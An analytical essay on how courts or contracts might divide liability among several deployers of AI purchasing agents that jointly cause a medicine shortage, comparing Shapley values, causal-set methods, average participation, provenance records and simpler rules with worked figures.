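A deployer can gain by misstating its risk tolerance only if the shares depend on it. If they do, A can lower its bill by claiming to care only about average losses. In the earlier example, that raises B's bill from 3.36 million to 4.45 million. B then has a reason to make the same claim, and if it does, the shares return to the plain-average amounts. A regulator could deter false claims by also using the stated tolerances to divide risk in an insurance pool, where a deployer that claimed not to mind risk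 would have to carry all of it. Basing liability on plain averages is a simpler way to avoid the problem.

### A million hypothetical shortages

Computing the Shapley value for 20 deployers requires 1,048,576 harm figures. All but one are hypothetical, so someone must estimate them with a simulator that reproduces the agents, the supplier's stock and the patients' needs.

The maximum-entropy baseline adds no combinations of actions if each deployer has only two admissible actions, because the calculation already covers every mix of cautious and aggressive actions. With three actions each, ten deployers have 59,049 combinations instead of 1,024.

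Sampling reduces the work. An analyst can estimate the Shapley value by drawing many random orders, switching the deployers to their actual conduct one at a time in each order, and averaging the harm that each deployer adds. For a maximum-entropy baseline, the analyst also draws every deployer's starting action at random from the baseline distribution.

If the harm a deployer adds always lies between 0 and 12 million, averaging over 900 random orders of the deployers gives each estimated share a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of at most 0.2 million. For 20 deployers, that takes fewer than 19,000 harm figures. With a fixed cautious baseline, the estimated shares still add up exactly, and a deployer that never affects the harm still pays nothing. Two experts could get slightly different results, so a court should fix the sampling method before either expert knows the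 result.

More sampling cannot correct a simulator's errors. If the simulator puts A's standalone harm at 4 million instead of 2 million, A's share is 1 million too high no matter how many orders the analyst samples.

*Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, 2026) reduces the computation by considering only small groups of components. Its method compares each component of a failed system with that component's specification and looks for causal sets, the smallest groups of components whose repair would have prevented the failure. A component's liability is the average improvement from repairing it after the rest of a causal set has been repaired, scaled so that all the liabilities add up to one.

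The method checks only causal sets up to a chosen size. With 20 components and a limit of three, that means 1,350 sets. Aryan and colleagues cite evidence that failures rarely require larger sets, but a shared medicine market may be an exception, since preventing a shortage could require many buyers to be cautious at once.

Their idea of causal non-interaction shows when a low limit is safe. Two components are non-interacting if no causal set contains both. For example, suppose a car crashes only if its braking system and its lane-changing system both fail. Repairing either system prevents the crash, so no causal set includes parts of both. If each system has three components, the search covers 14 groups instead of 63.

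This use of "non-interaction" can be misleading. In the medicine example, 6 million of harm occurs only when A and B are both aggressive. Either could prevent this harm by being cautious, so A and B count as non-interacting for it, even though it results from their interaction in the ordinary sense.

The method also depends on what counts as a failure. If any harm counts, both deployers must be cautious to prevent it. A's caution then adds an improvement of 2 million and B's adds 4 million, so A owes 4 million and B owes 8 million. If only harm above 5 million counts, caution by either deployer is enough, and each owes 6 million. A contract using this method would therefore have to set the threshold in advance.

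Aryan and colleagues compared their method with the Shapley value on 1,000 random linear systems for each size from 5 to 14 components. The two usually agreed. They measured disagreement by adding up the differences between the components' shares, which can total at most 2. With a limit of three, the total never exceeded 0.4 in the five-component systems but did in about 7% of the 14-component ones. The paper calls these percentages p-values, but they are frequencies. A difference of 0.4 would move 2.4 million of a 12 million bill from some parties to others. A 7% rate of differences that large is high for a court, though it may be acceptable in a contract between a manufacturer and its suppliers.

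### When better conduct raises the bill

The Shapley value can also increase a deployer's share when that deployer reduces the harm. Suppose A has a third way to order, which causes 11 million of harm when B is aggressive and 5 million when B is cautious. When B is aggressive, switching from ordinary aggressive ordering to this method lowers the harm by 1 million. But A's share rises to ½ × 5 + ½ × (11 − 4) = 6 million, because the new method would have caused more harm than ordinary aggressive ordering if B had been cautious.

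*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proves that no method can meet Shapley's efficiency, symmetry and null player conditions and also ensure that an agent's blame never rises when it improves the joint result while the others' conduct stays the same. The Shapley value lacks this last property. Charging each agent its full marginal harm has it, but can collect more than the total harm.

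Their compromise, average participation, gives up the requirement that the shares add up to the whole loss. It divides the loss that each group of agents could have avoided equally among the members that matter to the outcome, then averages each agent's shares over all groups. In the medicine example, A could have avoided 8 million alone, B 10 million alone, and both together 12 million. A owes (8 + 6)/3 = 4.67 million and B (10 + 6)/3 = 5.33 million, which leaves the victims 2 million short. If A switches to the third method, its bill falls to 4.17 million. Average participation guarantees that an agent's bill falls when it improves only if the change doesn't affect which agents matter to the outcome.

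Researchers tested several methods in two simulations. In a grid world, one agent steered and another could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent planned with a model of the first agent's behaviour, whose accuracy the researchers could vary. The overriding agent received the least blame when its model was correct under average participation and the marginal-harm charge, but not under the Shapley value.

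In the other simulation, four agents moved through a graph and were rewarded at each step if enough of them chose the lower path, but all of them always chose the upper one. Charging each agent for its marginal harm made every agent responsible for the entire loss when one agent on the lower path would have been enough, and made none responsible when at least two were needed. The Shapley shares always added up to the full loss.

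Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested the methods with imperfect estimates of the agents' behaviour. Using a single best estimate in the Shapley formula typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. They therefore propose charging each agent the lowest amount consistent with the evidence. If A's standalone harm could be anywhere from 1 million to 3 million, A would owe 4.5 million and B 6.5 million, leaving 1 million unpaid.

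This protects deployers from blame that results only from missing data, but it also rewards them for keeping poor records. A court could give the benefit of the doubt only to deployers that kept the required logs.

Even complete logs are not enough to answer every hypothetical question. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) examine a simulated sepsis patient whose treatment failed. They estimate that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at one step. About 46% of the override's effect came through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and 54% through changes in the patient's condition. They then use the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI.

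The same approach could separate the effect of A's orders on the stock from their effect on B's later purchases. But several causal models can fit the same observations and still give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise. The researchers have to add assumptions about how chance affects outcomes, and no log can confirm those assumptions.

### Records made before the harm

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that developers and deployers should build the necessary records into agents from the start. Before deployment, developers and deployers would document how models, tools and companies depend on one another. During operation, the system would keep structured records of each step and monitor for signs of failure. The companies would agree on their duties in advance, and researchers would monitor harms that build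 up slowly across many users.

The proposal measures a party's causal contribution as the fall in the probability of harm if that party's decisions were removed or neutralised. Responsibility is proportional to this contribution, provided the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remainder falls on institutions that could have closed the gap but did not. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonably informed party should have known, so a deployer cannot escape responsibility by avoiding information.

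If no remainder were left, contributions of 8 and 10 would divide the 12 million into 5.33 million for A and 6.67 million for B. But if either agent alone would have caused the whole shortage, the measure would fail as the but-for test does, because both contributions would be zero and institutions would bear all the responsibility. The records would still be valuable, but a court should combine them with a rule that compares groups of deployers.

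Hu and colleagues tested monitors on four sets of agent tasks, including web browsing and work in a computer terminal. Monitors trained on earlier runs predicted failures from partial records much better than random guessing. In the browsing tests, one warning sign was an early return to the home page, typically a quarter of the way through a run, with an estimated failure risk of 0.857. Hu and colleagues present these results as evidence that a causal signal can be measured during a run. The results show that failures can be predicted, which could help stop an agent in time, but they do not establish how much each company contributed to a failure.

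One objection is that the records would be expensive and favour large companies. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust limits adoption more than the cost of records does. That may be true for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't help a small hospital group pay for the logging. A regulator could require full records only for agents that buy scarce goods or can cause serious harm in other ways.

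### Simpler rules

Some rules need much less evidence than the Shapley value. This table compares how much each deployer would save, in millions of dollars, by becoming cautious when the other is aggressive.

| Rule | A saves | B saves | Collected if both are aggressive | Harm figures needed for 20 deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, cautious baseline | 5 | 7 | 12 | 1,048,576 |
| Average participation | 4.67 | 5.33 | 10 | 1,048,576 |
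| Full marginal harm | 8 | 10 | 18 | 21 |
| Equal shares among aggressive deployers | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| *What society saves* | *8* | *10* | | |

Equal shares give A a stronger incentive than the Shapley value does, and B a weaker one. They need no simulator, but they charge a small buyer as much as one that nearly caused the shortage alone. They work best when the deployers are similar or the harm is too small to justify hiring an expert.

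A jury that assigns fault percentages can consider warnings and intentions, which no harm table includes, but the effect on deployers' care is unpredictable. If a jury assigned A 80% of the blame, A would save 9.6 million by being cautious, more than the 8 million society saves, while B would save only 2.4 million.

A fixed safe default, as in Chen's insurance toll, is easier to apply, but the charges don't add up to the harm. They total 6 million if the contract sets each charge as if the other deployer had been cautious, and 18 million if it uses the other's actual conduct. Charging deployers in the order they buy would collect exactly 12 million, but the second buyer would pay for all the harm from the interaction. Agents would then have a reason to buy before their rivals, which could make the shortage worse.

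Landes and Posner's result implies that the exact division matters less for prevention if courts can set and enforce an efficient standard of care. A court could then divide small claims by a cheap method and save the full Shapley calculation for large ones, where a fair division justifies the cost of the evidence. Without such a standard, even a correctly calculated Shapley share would leave A with a reason to keep ordering aggressively whenever its profit was between 5 million and 8 million.
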